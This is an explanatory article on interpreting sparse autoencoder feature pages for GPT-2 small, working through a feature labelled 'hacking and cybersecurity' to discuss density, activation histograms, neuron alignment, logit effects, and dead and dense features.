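# Reading a sparse autoencoder feature from its activation histogram, neuron alignment and logit effects

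## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what its page shows

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts people can understand. Each part is called a *feature*, and its *activation* is zero on most text and positive on the rest. An SAE may have thousands or millions of features, and training doesn't name them. Researchers work out what a feature represents from its *feature page* (often called a dashboard), a standard display that shows how often the feature activates, on which texts, and which next words it makes more or less likely.

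### Why the neurons are not enough

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and still a standard test model for interpretability researchers, keeps a vector of 768 numbers at every token position. This vector is the *residual stream*. Each of the model's twelve layers reads it and adds to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the *unembedding* turns the vector into *logits*, which are raw scores for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

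The layers contain *neurons*, units that each compute a single number from the residual stream. A few neurons roughly track one subject, such as French or hacking, but most don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic paper that set the pattern for feature pages, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

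One explanation for such neurons is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. It gives each concept its own direction in activation space, which is a combination of many neurons. These directions have to overlap because there are more of them than neurons. The overlap does little harm as long as each concept is rare, because two concepts that share neurons will seldom appear on the same token. But since each neuron takes part in many directions, it responds to a mix of concepts.

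Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to several unrelated things even without it. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours this neuron. Because of this argument and their own failed attempts, the Anthropic group stopped trying to build models whose neurons each respond to one thing and chose to decompose ordinary models after training.

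### The equations

Take **x** to be the vector of activations at one token position, for instance the 768 numbers of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

The decoder then uses those activations to rebuild the vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

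Here $W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, with one row per feature. The bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a fixed vector, a kind of typical activation, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Together with the encoder bias $\mathbf{b}_e$, it sets a threshold, so a feature fires only when **x** points far enough along that feature's row of $W_e$. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a column of the decoder's weight matrix, of length one in the Anthropic setup, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how much of $\mathbf{d}_i$ goes into the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

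Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many millions of tokens:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Minimising the squared distance makes the reconstruction more accurate. The sum is the sparsity penalty (an L1 penalty), which grows with total activation, and λ sets its weight. Without a penalty like this, the problem would have no useful answer, because infinitely many sets of 3,072 feature activations could reproduce a vector of only 768 numbers. The penalty pushes training towards solutions in which nearly all the activations are zero.

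*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Joseph Bloom, 2024) describes twelve SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 small, each with about 25,000 features. At layer 8, an average of only 65 features fired on any given token, and the reconstruction accounted for 92.6% of the variance in the activations. When Bloom ran the model on the reconstructed vectors in place of the real ones, its loss at predicting the next token rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.45, because the SAE misses some information that the model uses.

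The SAE is trained only on the language model's activations, and its objective contains no term for the model's output. Suppose a feature that fires on Arabic text also raises the probability of Arabic tokens. Bricken and colleagues count this agreement as evidence that the model uses the feature, because the training procedure did not build the agreement in.

Every feature therefore has two directions. Its row of the encoder matrix determines when the feature fires, and its column of the decoder matrix, $\mathbf{d}_i$, is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Some designs force the two directions to be the same, but Bloom and the Anthropic group let them differ. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's two directions, an angle of 60 degrees. He attributes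 this to their different roles. The encoder direction has to distinguish the feature from similar ones, while the decoder direction has to approximate the feature itself as well as possible, regardless of interference. The 2026 paper *Query Lens* interprets the two separately, using the encoder side for the inputs that activate a feature and the decoder side for the outputs it promotes.

### The panels of a feature page

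To produce some panels, the software runs a large sample of documents through the language model, feeds the activations at the chosen layer to the SAE, and records where each feature fires. It computes the remaining panels from the weights alone, so they don't depend on the sampled text.

*Density*, computed from the run, is the share of sampled tokens on which the feature's activation is above zero. The *activation histogram* shows how the activations above zero are distributed. The *example texts* are passages from the sample, shaded to show how strongly the feature fires on each token. Anthropic's original display drew them from several levels of activation. Readers tend to look at the strongest examples first, but Johnny Lin and Bloom caution in *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* that these can mislead, so their website lets visitors enter their own text to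 see whether the feature responds.

The software also uses the run to find *correlated neurons*. It compares each neuron's values across the sample with the feature's activations on the same tokens, then lists the neurons that rise and fall most closely with the feature. One column gives the Pearson correlation, and another gives the cosine similarity, which is the same calculation without first subtracting each series' average.

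The *automatic label* depends indirectly on the run. According to Neuronpedia's documentation page *SAE Features*, the site showed a feature's top activations to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and asked for an explanation. A language model also scored some explanations out of 100. Because the labelling model works from texts on which the feature fires, a label is a guess about when the feature fires, and features with nearly identical labels can affect the output quite differently.

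*Neuron alignment* lists the largest coordinates of the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, with each one's share of the direction's L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of all the coordinates). Computing it requires no text. Each coordinate corresponds to a neuron if the SAE works on a layer's neurons, or to a dimension of the residual stream if it works on the residual stream. In the residual stream case, the word "neuron" in this heading and in "correlated neurons" is left over from the display's origins.

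*Positive and negative logits* are the two ends of a long list. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, a post on statistics for SAE features, defines the list as the product of the unembedding $W_U$ and the decoder direction:

$$\mathbf{w}_i = W_U\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

This gives one number, a *logit weight*, for every token in the vocabulary. The page lists the tokens with the highest and lowest weights. A weight of 1 means that each extra unit of the feature's activation adds 1 to that token's logit, ignoring a rescaling that the model applies just before the unembedding. The weights cover only the direct path to the logits, so they leave out any effect that a feature in the middle of a model has through later layers. Bricken and colleagues did not have this problem because their model had only one layer.

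A feature's density, histogram, example texts, correlated neurons and label come from running the model on text. They depend on when the feature fires, which its encoder direction determines. Neuron alignment and logit effects are computed from the weights, using the feature's decoder direction. If the label and logit effects point to the same concept, two separately computed pieces of evidence agree, but a conflict between them doesn't necessarily mean the page contains an error.

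### From Anthropic's visualisations to Neuronpedia

Bricken and colleagues published the original pages in October 2023, for every feature in 90 dictionaries (a *dictionary* is the full set of features in one SAE). Those pages also had a panel showing how the probability of each token in an example changed when the researchers set the feature to zero, which is called *ablation*. Later versions do not always keep this panel.

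Callum McDougall then wrote code that reproduced the display for other people's SAEs. Bloom's early 2024 release used this code and came with a warning to ignore the left-hand column, where Anthropic's layout has the neuron tables, for the time being. McDougall turned the code into a public library, *sae-vis*. His announcement post describes one view that starts from a feature and another that starts from a prompt and ranks the features that respond to it. He no longer actively maintains *sae-vis*, but a detached fork, *SAEDashboard* from Decode Research (2024), continues the work and can produce pages in bulk.

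Most readers now see these pages on Neuronpedia, a public website that Lin develops. Volunteers first used the site to write explanations of neurons. It later began hosting SAE features, which it displayed using sae_vis. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code.

### Feature 106

One page on that site is a good example because the model and dictionary are small and the label is plain. It describes feature 106 in an SAE that Bloom trained for a release called "Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small", which Neuronpedia dates to July 2024. The release contains dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer, so that researchers can see a broad feature split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. The dictionary containing feature 106 has 3,072 features, four for each dimension of the residual stream.

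The SAE takes its input from the residual stream just before layer 8. Layers are numbered from zero, so eight layers have already written to the stream and four have not. The software computed the statistics on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. In the values below, which come from Neuronpedia, ␣ marks a space at the start of a token. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a token with this space usually begins a new word, and a token without it usually continues one.

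| Panel | Published values for feature 106 |
|---|---|
| Automatic label (by GPT-3.5-Turbo) | "words related to hacking and cybersecurity" |
| Density | 0.900% |
| Neuron alignment: dimension, value, share of L1 norm | 723: +0.12, 0.5%<br>35: +0.10, 0.5%<br>701: +0.09, 0.4% |
| Correlated neurons: dimension, Pearson correlation as printed, cosine similarity | 288: +0.12, 0.09<br>326: +0.10, 0.07<br>723: +0.09, 0.06 |
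| Positive logits | ␣hackers 1.01<br>␣hacker 1.00<br>CVE 0.97<br>intosh 0.93<br>ware 0.89<br>ionage 0.88<br>WARE 0.86<br>␣vulnerabilities 0.86<br>␣hacking 0.84<br>␣breach 0.84 |
| Negative logits | zl −0.71<br>␣Presbyter −0.71<br>␣Kinn −0.70<br>coat −0.68<br>ŃĶ −0.67<br>␣Towns −0.67<br>alist −0.67<br>ikk −0.66<br>vation −0.66<br>␣Relative −0.65 |

(ŃĶ is how the vocabulary file displays a pair of raw bytes, a piece of some non-Latin character.)

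The printed Pearson correlations look wrong. They are +0.12, +0.10 and +0.09, the same as the three alignment values and in the same order, even though the two panels list different dimensions and measure different things. Three other Neuronpedia pages show the same repetition, so it is probably not a coincidence. The repeated values are 0.13, 0.11 and 0.10 for a feature at layer 6; 0.27, 0.17 and 0.15 for another feature in that dictionary; and 0.11, 0.09 and 0.09 for a feature in the 24,576-feature dictionary of Bloom's own series. A display fault most likely copies the alignment values into the correlation column. If so, the real correlations for dimensions 288, 326 and 723 are missing from the page, and only the cosine similarities, which show no such repetition, are useful.

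## How often and how strongly the cybersecurity feature fires

Feature 106 has a density of 0.900%, so its activation is above zero on nine tokens in every thousand. Neuronpedia lists a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, which gives:

$$24{,}576 \times 128 = 3{,}145{,}728 \text{ tokens}$$

$$0.00900 \times 3{,}145{,}728 \approx 28{,}300 \text{ firings}$$

A *firing* here is any activation above zero on a single token, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10. The feature fires slightly more than once per passage on average, although a feature for hacking probably fires many times in a few articles and not at all in most others.

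The density most likely comes from this sample of 24,576 passages, because the software has to run the SAE on them anyway to find example texts. The page doesn't state this outright. It lists the passages as "Prompts (Dashboard)" and prints the density separately. The documentation for *SAEDashboard* mentions a setting for the total number of prompts but doesn't explain how the software calculates density. If the density came from other text, 28,300 would be an estimate for this sample and not a count.

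### Whether 0.9% is high

The average density in a dictionary is the average number of features that fire on a token, divided by the total number of features. In Bloom's 24,576-feature SAE for layer 8, about 65 features fire on each token, so the average density is 0.27%. Feature 106 fires more than three times as often as the average feature.

However, feature 106's own dictionary has only an eighth as many features, so each one has to cover more of the text. Bloom's model card, *Feature Splitting SAEs*, describes the training method as identical to that of the earlier SAEs but doesn't give the number of features that fire per token. If that number were also 65, the average density would be 2.1%, and feature 106 would be below average.

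As a rough guide, Bloom writes in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that most features in a healthy SAE have densities from 0.001% or 0.01% up to 0.1%, and he regards features above 1% as too dense. Feature 106 is just under the 1% limit. Bloom adds that the healthy range varies with the model and the size of the SAE, as his own layer 8 results show. An average of 65 of the 24,576 features fire on each token. If all the features had densities of 0.1% or less, at most 25 would fire, so features above 0.1% must account for at least 40 of the 65. His training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, also says that the main peak of the density distribution moves upwards from layer to layer. A density of 0.9% at layer 8 is therefore not a sign that something went wrong in training.

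### What the density implies for the label

The density does limit how accurate the label can be. Suppose a feature fires 28,300 times on a text that contains only 3,000 words about hacking. Even if it fires on every one of those words, the other 25,300 firings must be on something else. In general, if *p* is the feature's density and *c* is the share of all tokens that belong to the concept, then:

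$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{P(\text{concept and fires})}{p} \le \frac{c}{p}$$

The inequality holds because the overlap between the concept and the firings can't be larger than the concept itself.

Neuronpedia doesn't publish a count of hacking-related words in its sample, so any value of *c* is an assumption. For example, if one passage in a hundred were about hacking, and one token in ten in those passages were a hacking-related word, *c* would be 0.1%. The table shows the limit for this value and three others.

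| Assumed share of hacking-related tokens | Such tokens in the sample | Largest possible share of firings on them | Fewest firings on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 900 | 3% | 27,400 |
| 0.1% | 3,100 | 11% | 25,200 |
| 0.3% | 9,400 | 33% | 18,900 |
| 0.9% | 28,300 | 100% | 0 |

For half of the firings to be on hacking-related words, those words would have to make up at least 0.45% of the text, or about one token in 220. That seems high for a general collection of web pages. So if the label refers to individual words, as its wording suggests, it is probably wrong about most of the tokens on which feature 106 fires.

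The real share could be well below the limit, which the feature would reach only if it fired on every hacking-related word. If it fires on only half of them, the largest possible share halves. Feature 106 also doesn't have to cover the whole subject alone, because other features in the dictionary respond to related topics. Neuronpedia labels feature 324 "mentions of security breaches and cyber attacks" and feature 2024 "words related to physical or cyber attacks". These two don't necessarily take tokens away from feature 106, since several features can fire on the same token.

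When a feature's density *p* is lower than the concept's frequency *c*, every firing could be on the concept, but the feature can fire on at most *p*/*c* of the concept's tokens. For example, Neuronpedia gives a density of 0.007% for feature 8790 in another of Bloom's dictionaries, labeled "terms related to cybersecurity". If 0.1% of tokens were hacking-related, that feature could fire on at most 7% of them.

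This depends on what counts as the concept. A feature might fire on nearly every token of an article about hacking, including "the" and the commas. If such articles made up 1% of the text, "text about hacking" could correctly describe all 28,300 firings, even though "words related to hacking" would be wrong for most of them. This is plausible because Bricken and colleagues found many features that respond to a context, such as a DNA sequence, rather than to particular words.

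The remaining firings could also be on related subjects, such as software, espionage or fraud, which would mean the label is too narrow. The feature might have a second, unrelated meaning that the label misses. Or many of the firings might be very weak and mean little, because the activation vector happened to point just far enough in the feature's direction to cross the threshold. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how strong the activations are and which texts produce them.

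### The activation histogram

To make an activation histogram, the software collects all of a feature's activations above zero, divides the range from zero to the largest activation into intervals of equal width, and draws a bar showing how many activations fall in each. Feature 106 has an activation of zero on 99.1% of tokens, so its histogram covers only the other 0.9%.

Text copies of feature 106's page don't include its histogram or example texts. They contain the message "No Known Activations", which can't be true of a feature with a density of 0.900%. The copy of feature 8790's page contains the same message, so the copies probably leave out the activation data. We therefore don't know the shape of feature 106's histogram or what share of its firings are weak.

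For most features, the tallest bars are at the left, among the weakest activations. Before applying the ReLU, the encoder computes a score for every token, and the feature fires when the score is positive. If the scores followed a bell curve, as they might for a direction with no particular meaning, a density of 0.9% would place the threshold about 2.4 standard deviations above the average score. Roughly three-quarters of the firings would be within half a standard deviation of the threshold, and only 4% would be more than one standard deviation above it, which helps explain the tall bars at the left. If the direction represents a concept, tokens that express it get much higher scores, which adds a long tail or a separate hump on the right.

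The sparsity penalty also shifts activations to the left. Consider one feature in isolation, whose direction is present in the activation vector with strength *a*. With a decoder direction of length one, training minimises

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

where *f* is the activation. The minimum is at *f* = *a* − λ/2 when *a* is larger than λ/2, and at zero otherwise. The penalty therefore makes each activation λ/2 weaker than an accurate reconstruction would need.

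#### Counting firings or adding up activation

The weak firings may have little effect on the model even if they are numerous. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, 900 times with an activation of about 1 and 100 times with an activation of about 20. The weak firings make up 90% of the count but only about 31% of the total activation, because they add up to about 900 and the strong ones to about 2,000.

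The total is often the more useful measure because a feature's contribution to the reconstruction is proportional to its activation. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the feature's effect on the logits is also proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. They believe that strong activations matter more in larger models too, but acknowledge that their argument for this rests on conjectures and heuristics. They also plot a version of the histogram that weights each firing by its activation, an idea from earlier work by Cammarata and colleagues.

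The density limit applies to the number of firings, not to the total activation. In the example above, a label that fits only the 100 strong firings is wrong for 90% of firings but accounts for 69% of the total activation. Feature 106's label could likewise describe most of the feature's total activation even if only a tenth of its firings are on hacking-related words. Checking this would require the missing histogram and examples.

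#### Why the strongest examples are not enough

Feature 106's automatic label is based on its top activations, so it describes the right-hand end of the histogram, where there may be very few firings. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons that respond to a mix of unrelated things appear to have a single meaning when a researcher looks only at their strongest examples. The other meanings appear at weaker activations.

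They therefore divided each feature's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples evenly across them. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored the examples without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The top score, 14, required a confident and specific interpretation that matched both the texts and the logit effects. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

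The interpretations fitted strong activations better than weak ones. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, Arabic made up 25% of the weakest activations but 98% of those above 5. Bricken and colleagues suggest that weak activations can be inconsistent because the learned direction is at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would mean that the feature itself is not quite right.

Because the intervals have equal width, the few firings near the maximum get as much weight as the thousands near zero, so the high median doesn't mean that the interpretations cover most firings. Equal-width intervals are a good way to find out whether the meaning changes with strength, but measuring how often a label is right also requires sampling firings at random.

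#### How the encoder changes the left edge

The shape of the histogram near zero depends on the encoder's activation function. Feature 106's SAE uses a plain ReLU, so a token that barely crosses the threshold gets an activation barely above zero.

A *JumpReLU* encoder sets every score below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged. If the threshold is 2, the histogram has an empty gap between 0 and 2, because a score such as 1.9 becomes 0.

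A *TopK* encoder keeps the *k* highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. The cut-off varies from token to token because it depends on how strongly the other features respond. Low scores are kept less often than high ones, so the histogram tends to thin out gradually on the left instead of starting at a fixed value. The average density of a TopK dictionary is *k* divided by the number of features, so it is known in advance.

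A ReLU feature's density includes all of its barely positive activations, whereas a JumpReLU encoder would set many of them to zero. Two features could therefore respond to a concept in the same way and still have quite different densities.

### Dead and nearly dead features

Some features never fire. In the 4,096-feature dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 were *dead*, meaning they fired on none of 100 million examples. A dead feature can't recover through ordinary training because the ReLU's output stays at zero when its input changes slightly, so training has no information about how to adjust the feature's weights.

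The Anthropic group dealt with this by *resampling*. At four points in training, they gave new weights to features that hadn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps, aimed at inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Bloom tried *ghost gradients*, an extra term in the training objective that pushes dead features towards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. About 20% of his features were dead in the first layer of GPT-2 small, and none from layer 6 onwards. After he published these results, someone pointed out a bug in his ghost gradients code, and Bloom investigated and concluded that the later layers had few dead features mainly because he had made the dictionaries smaller. However, Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, report training changes that left few dead features even at their largest scales, including an SAE with 16 million features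 trained on GPT-4.

Whether a feature counts as dead depends on how much text the researchers test it on. A feature that fires on one token in a million would fire about three times in a sample of 3.1 million tokens, with roughly a 4% chance of not firing at all. Neuronpedia shows densities to three decimal places, so a feature with 15 firings in that sample would appear as 0.000%.

Bricken and colleagues also found 292 features that did fire, but on fewer than one example in a million. They noticed these features when they plotted the densities of a whole dictionary on a logarithmic scale. One plot had two peaks, near one token in ten million and one in 100,000. Almost all the features around the higher-density peak were interpretable, but almost none around the lower-density peak were. They called the lower-density group the *ultralow density cluster* and excluded it from their analysis,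 along with the dead features. The two groups can overlap in large dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty, but the researchers could still separate them by combining density with each feature's bias and the similarity between its encoder and decoder directions.

"Towards Monosemanticity" regards the cluster of rarely firing features as a product of SAE training and not a property of the language model. Longer training turns more of these features into dead ones, which supports this view. Nanda describes a replication in a comment published with the paper. More than half of his features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them fired together. The same direction appeared when he trained with other random seeds, which he took as a sign that it reflects something true about the model. But he couldn't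 interpret it, and when he forced a new SAE to avoid it, another cluster formed around a different direction. The two accounts are compatible, because the direction could reflect something real in the model even if the many features that duplicate it are useless.

Nanda's cut-off of one in 10,000 is a hundred times higher than Anthropic's. By his cut-off, feature 8790 would count as ultra-low frequency, although its label and top logits concern cybersecurity. A cut-off from one dictionary therefore shouldn't be used to judge the quality of features in another.

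### Very dense features

Dense features, at the other extreme, fire on 10% of tokens or more, at least 11 times as often as feature 106. Bloom describes them as generally uninterpretable but very helpful for reconstruction. He thinks a few are probably fine, such as one that represents whether a token begins with a space. Until recently, researchers didn't know whether most dense features were training artefacts or reflected something in the language model.

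Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They started with an SAE for layer 25 of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found the directions covered by its dense features, defined as those with densities above 10%. They then deleted those directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after deleting the directions of an equal number of non-dense features. They did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

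Deleting the dense directions left the new SAEs with very few dense features, while many formed as before in the control. If training produced dense features regardless of the data, they should have formed in both cases. The number of dense features levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training didn't remove them.

This is good evidence that dense features depend on particular directions in the model's activity, but the training method probably matters too. Bloom found that starting the decoder bias at a typical activation vector seemed to help avoid dense features. He saw none in his GPT-2 small SAEs after layer 5, but Sun and colleagues found dense features at layer 11 of GPT-2 with a TopK SAE.

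#### Pairs of opposite features

Dense features often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A single feature can't represent both ends of a scale because its activation is never negative, so the SAE uses one feature for each end. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each feature *i* a score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

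Here **e** and **d** are a feature's encoder and decoder directions. If another feature's encoder and decoder directions are nearly opposite to these, both cosines are close to −1, so their product is close to 1. Two nearly identical features would also score close to 1, but the researchers found no such cases. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

#### What dense features represent

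Sun and colleagues then looked for meanings in the published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using densities from Neuronpedia. They used an automated test to identify each of six groups.

| Group | What the features track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The main idea of the current passage, which varies between texts | Steering changes the topic as expected in over 75% of the cases where it changes |
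| Nullspace | Directions that the unembedding almost ignores | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies in the ten most ignored directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most raised or most lowered tokens share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
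| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Context-binding features are particularly hard to label automatically. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers tested such pairs by steering the model towards one feature or the other. A language model then judged which feature's example texts the output resembled more. For this pair, it rated the answer unclear in about 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. A label based on examples from many documents would either be vague or describe only some of them. The researchers acknowledge that the features might instead have a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

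The top tokens of a nullspace feature don't help interpret it, because they are usually rare tokens that the model barely learned. Some nullspace features affect how confident the model is. When the researchers removed one pair of these features from the activations at layer 25, the model's predictions became less spread out. The effect was much smaller when they held the final rescaling step fixed, which suggests the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence through that step. Nullspace features made up 40% of the dense features at this layer, and alphabet features another 20%.

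Even with these groups, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they studied. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of several sparse features. They still argue against removing dense features with a penalty in the training objective, which other researchers had proposed earlier in 2025. Their reason is that an SAE without dense features could miss signals that the model uses.

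Dense features can matter to a model and still be hard to interpret from examples. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. Its test presented five short stretches of protein, four on which a feature fired and one intruder, and counted the feature as interpretable if the judge found the intruder more than half the time, where chance was 20%. The examples came from across each feature's range of activations, not just the strongest. The researchers had to abandon an earlier comparison of features that fired often, because almost none had a clear interpretation, and they switched to less frequent features, between the 20th and 60th percentiles. "Often" here is relative to other features in a protein model, so the result doesn't give a density above which a GPT-2 feature becomes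 unreadable.

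## Which neurons the cybersecurity feature resembles

Two panels on feature 106's page compare it with individual neurons. The neuron alignment panel lists 723, 35 and 701, and the correlated neurons panel lists 288, 326 and 723. Only neuron 723 appears in both lists, although the panels have similar headings.

These numbers refer to dimensions of the residual stream, such as 723 for feature 106, and not to neurons. The layout comes from Bricken and colleagues, whose 2023 SAE took its input from the neurons of a one-layer model. Each of those neurons applies a non-linear function to its own input, separately from its neighbours, so it makes sense to ask what a particular neuron does. The layers read and write the residual stream through matrices, however, so in principle someone could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get a model with the same outputs but entirely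 different values in dimension 723.

Real models are not perfectly symmetrical in this way. For example, GPT-2's rescaling step multiplies each dimension by its own learned number. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that if some dimensions of the stream consistently hold extreme values, something in the model or its training must break the symmetry. GPT-2 small has such dimensions, and they affect how to read both panels.

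### Alignment comes from weights, correlation from data

Write *d*<sub>j</sub> for coordinate *j* of the feature's decoder direction. The alignment panel shows this coordinate and its share of the L1 norm:

$$\text{alignment}_j = d_j \qquad\qquad \text{share}_j = \frac{|d_j|}{\sum_k |d_k|}$$

If the direction has length one, *d*<sub>j</sub> is also the cosine of the angle between the direction and the axis of dimension *j*. A value of 1 would mean the feature writes only to that dimension. Feature 106's top value of 0.12 corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees, which is close to perpendicular.

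The panel probably leaves out large negative coordinates. The pages for feature 106 and four other features in this section show 15 alignment values, all positive. If the panel ranked coordinates by absolute value and both signs were equally common, the chance of all 15 being positive would be about 1 in 33,000.

The correlation panel needs a sample of text. Let *f*<sub>t</sub> be the feature's activation on token *t*, let *x*<sub>t,j</sub> be the value of dimension *j* on the same token, and let a bar denote an average over the sample. The Pearson correlation *r* and cosine similarity *c* are:

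$$r_j=\frac{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)(x_{t,j}-\bar x_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)^2\,\sum_t (x_{t,j}-\bar x_j)^2}} \qquad c_j=\frac{\sum_t f_t\,x_{t,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_t f_t^2\,\sum_t x_{t,j}^2}}$$

The researchers' choice of text doesn't affect the alignment values, but the correlations could be quite different for a sample of source code than for a sample of news articles.

To see how the two are related, split the value of dimension *j* into the feature's own contribution, *f*<sub>t</sub>*d*<sub>j</sub>, and everything else, *e*<sub>t,j</sub>. With σ for standard deviations, the correlation becomes:

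$$r_j = d_j\,\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_j} + \frac{\text{Cov}(f,e_j)}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_j}$$

The first term increases with alignment, which may be why dimension 723 is in both of feature 106's lists. But if the dimension varies a lot for other reasons, σ<sub>j</sub> is large and the term is small. The second term depends on what else is active on the tokens where the feature fires. If other features also respond to articles about hacking and write to dimension 288, that dimension will correlate with feature 106 even if feature 106 hardly writes to it.

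### Feature 106 against a random direction

A top alignment of 0.12 means little without knowing what chance would produce. To choose a direction at random, draw 768 numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and rescale them so that the vector has length one. The coordinates then have a standard deviation of 1/√768, about 0.036. On average, the largest of them is 3.16 standard deviations above zero. The average absolute value is √(2/π) standard deviations, which gives the expected L1 norm:

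$$\frac{3.16}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.114 \qquad\qquad 768\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 22.1$$

The table compares the three largest coordinates of a random direction with Neuronpedia's values for feature 106 and with those of feature 5569 from Bloom's 24,576-feature dictionary for the same layer.

| Rank | Random direction | Feature 106 | Feature 5569 |
|---|---|---|---|
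| 1 | 0.114 (0.5% of L1) | 0.12 (0.5%) | 0.38 (1.9%) |
| 2 | 0.103 (0.5%) | 0.10 (0.5%) | 0.21 (1.1%) |
| 3 | 0.098 (0.4%) | 0.09 (0.4%) | 0.14 (0.7%) |

Feature 106's neuron alignment is almost exactly what we would expect from a random direction. About 42% of random directions would have a top value that rounds to 0.12 or more. The L1 norm also fits, since the three values and their rounded shares imply a norm between about 21 and 23. There is no sign that feature 106 is especially aligned with dimension 723 or any other dimension.

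This is not evidence against the feature, because the comparison only tests whether its direction lines up with the axes. A direction that represents hacking perfectly could still be spread over all 768 of them. Learned directions are also not random in relation to one another. A commenter on *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* compared the frequently firing features in Nanda's SAE and found a variance of 0.002 in their cosine similarities, four times the value for random directions.

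### Feature 5569, which does favour a dimension

Feature 5569's top coordinate is 0.38, on dimension 480. This is more than ten standard deviations above zero, so chance can't explain it. But dimension 480 accounts for only 14% of the direction's squared length, because the squared coordinates add up to one and 0.38 squared is about 0.14. The other 767 dimensions account for the remaining 86%.

Neuronpedia labels the feature "terms related to computer security and procedures", but its top logits have no obvious connection with security:

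| Panel | Published values for feature 5569 |
|---|---|
| Density | 0.455% |
| Positive logits, from 0.99 down to 0.70 | ␣consisting, ␣akin, ␣wherein, ␣resembling, ␣thats, ␣whose, ␣named, ifier, ␣comprising, ␣somewhere |
| Negative logits, from −0.67 to −0.63, leaving out three Japanese fragments | sites, ␣Regions, ␣channels, doms, ␣fixtures, issues, thumbnails |

Most of the raised tokens can follow a noun and begin a description of it, as in "a program consisting of" or "a procedure akin to". The lowered tokens in the table are nearly all plural nouns or plural endings. Given both lists, the feature may fire on a singular noun the text has just introduced and make a description more likely to follow. The nouns in its strongest examples might often be technical, and the label would then describe the subject of those examples but miss the grammatical pattern. This explanation is a guess,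 and testing it would require the example texts.

The alignment panel doesn't help to choose between the label and the logits. It shows that the feature writes unusually strongly to dimension 480, but this is only informative to a reader who knows what that dimension does. If it were a neuron, the reader could next look at the texts on which it fires. The same is possible for a dimension of the stream, but every layer so far has written to it, so its value may be the sum of many unrelated contributions.

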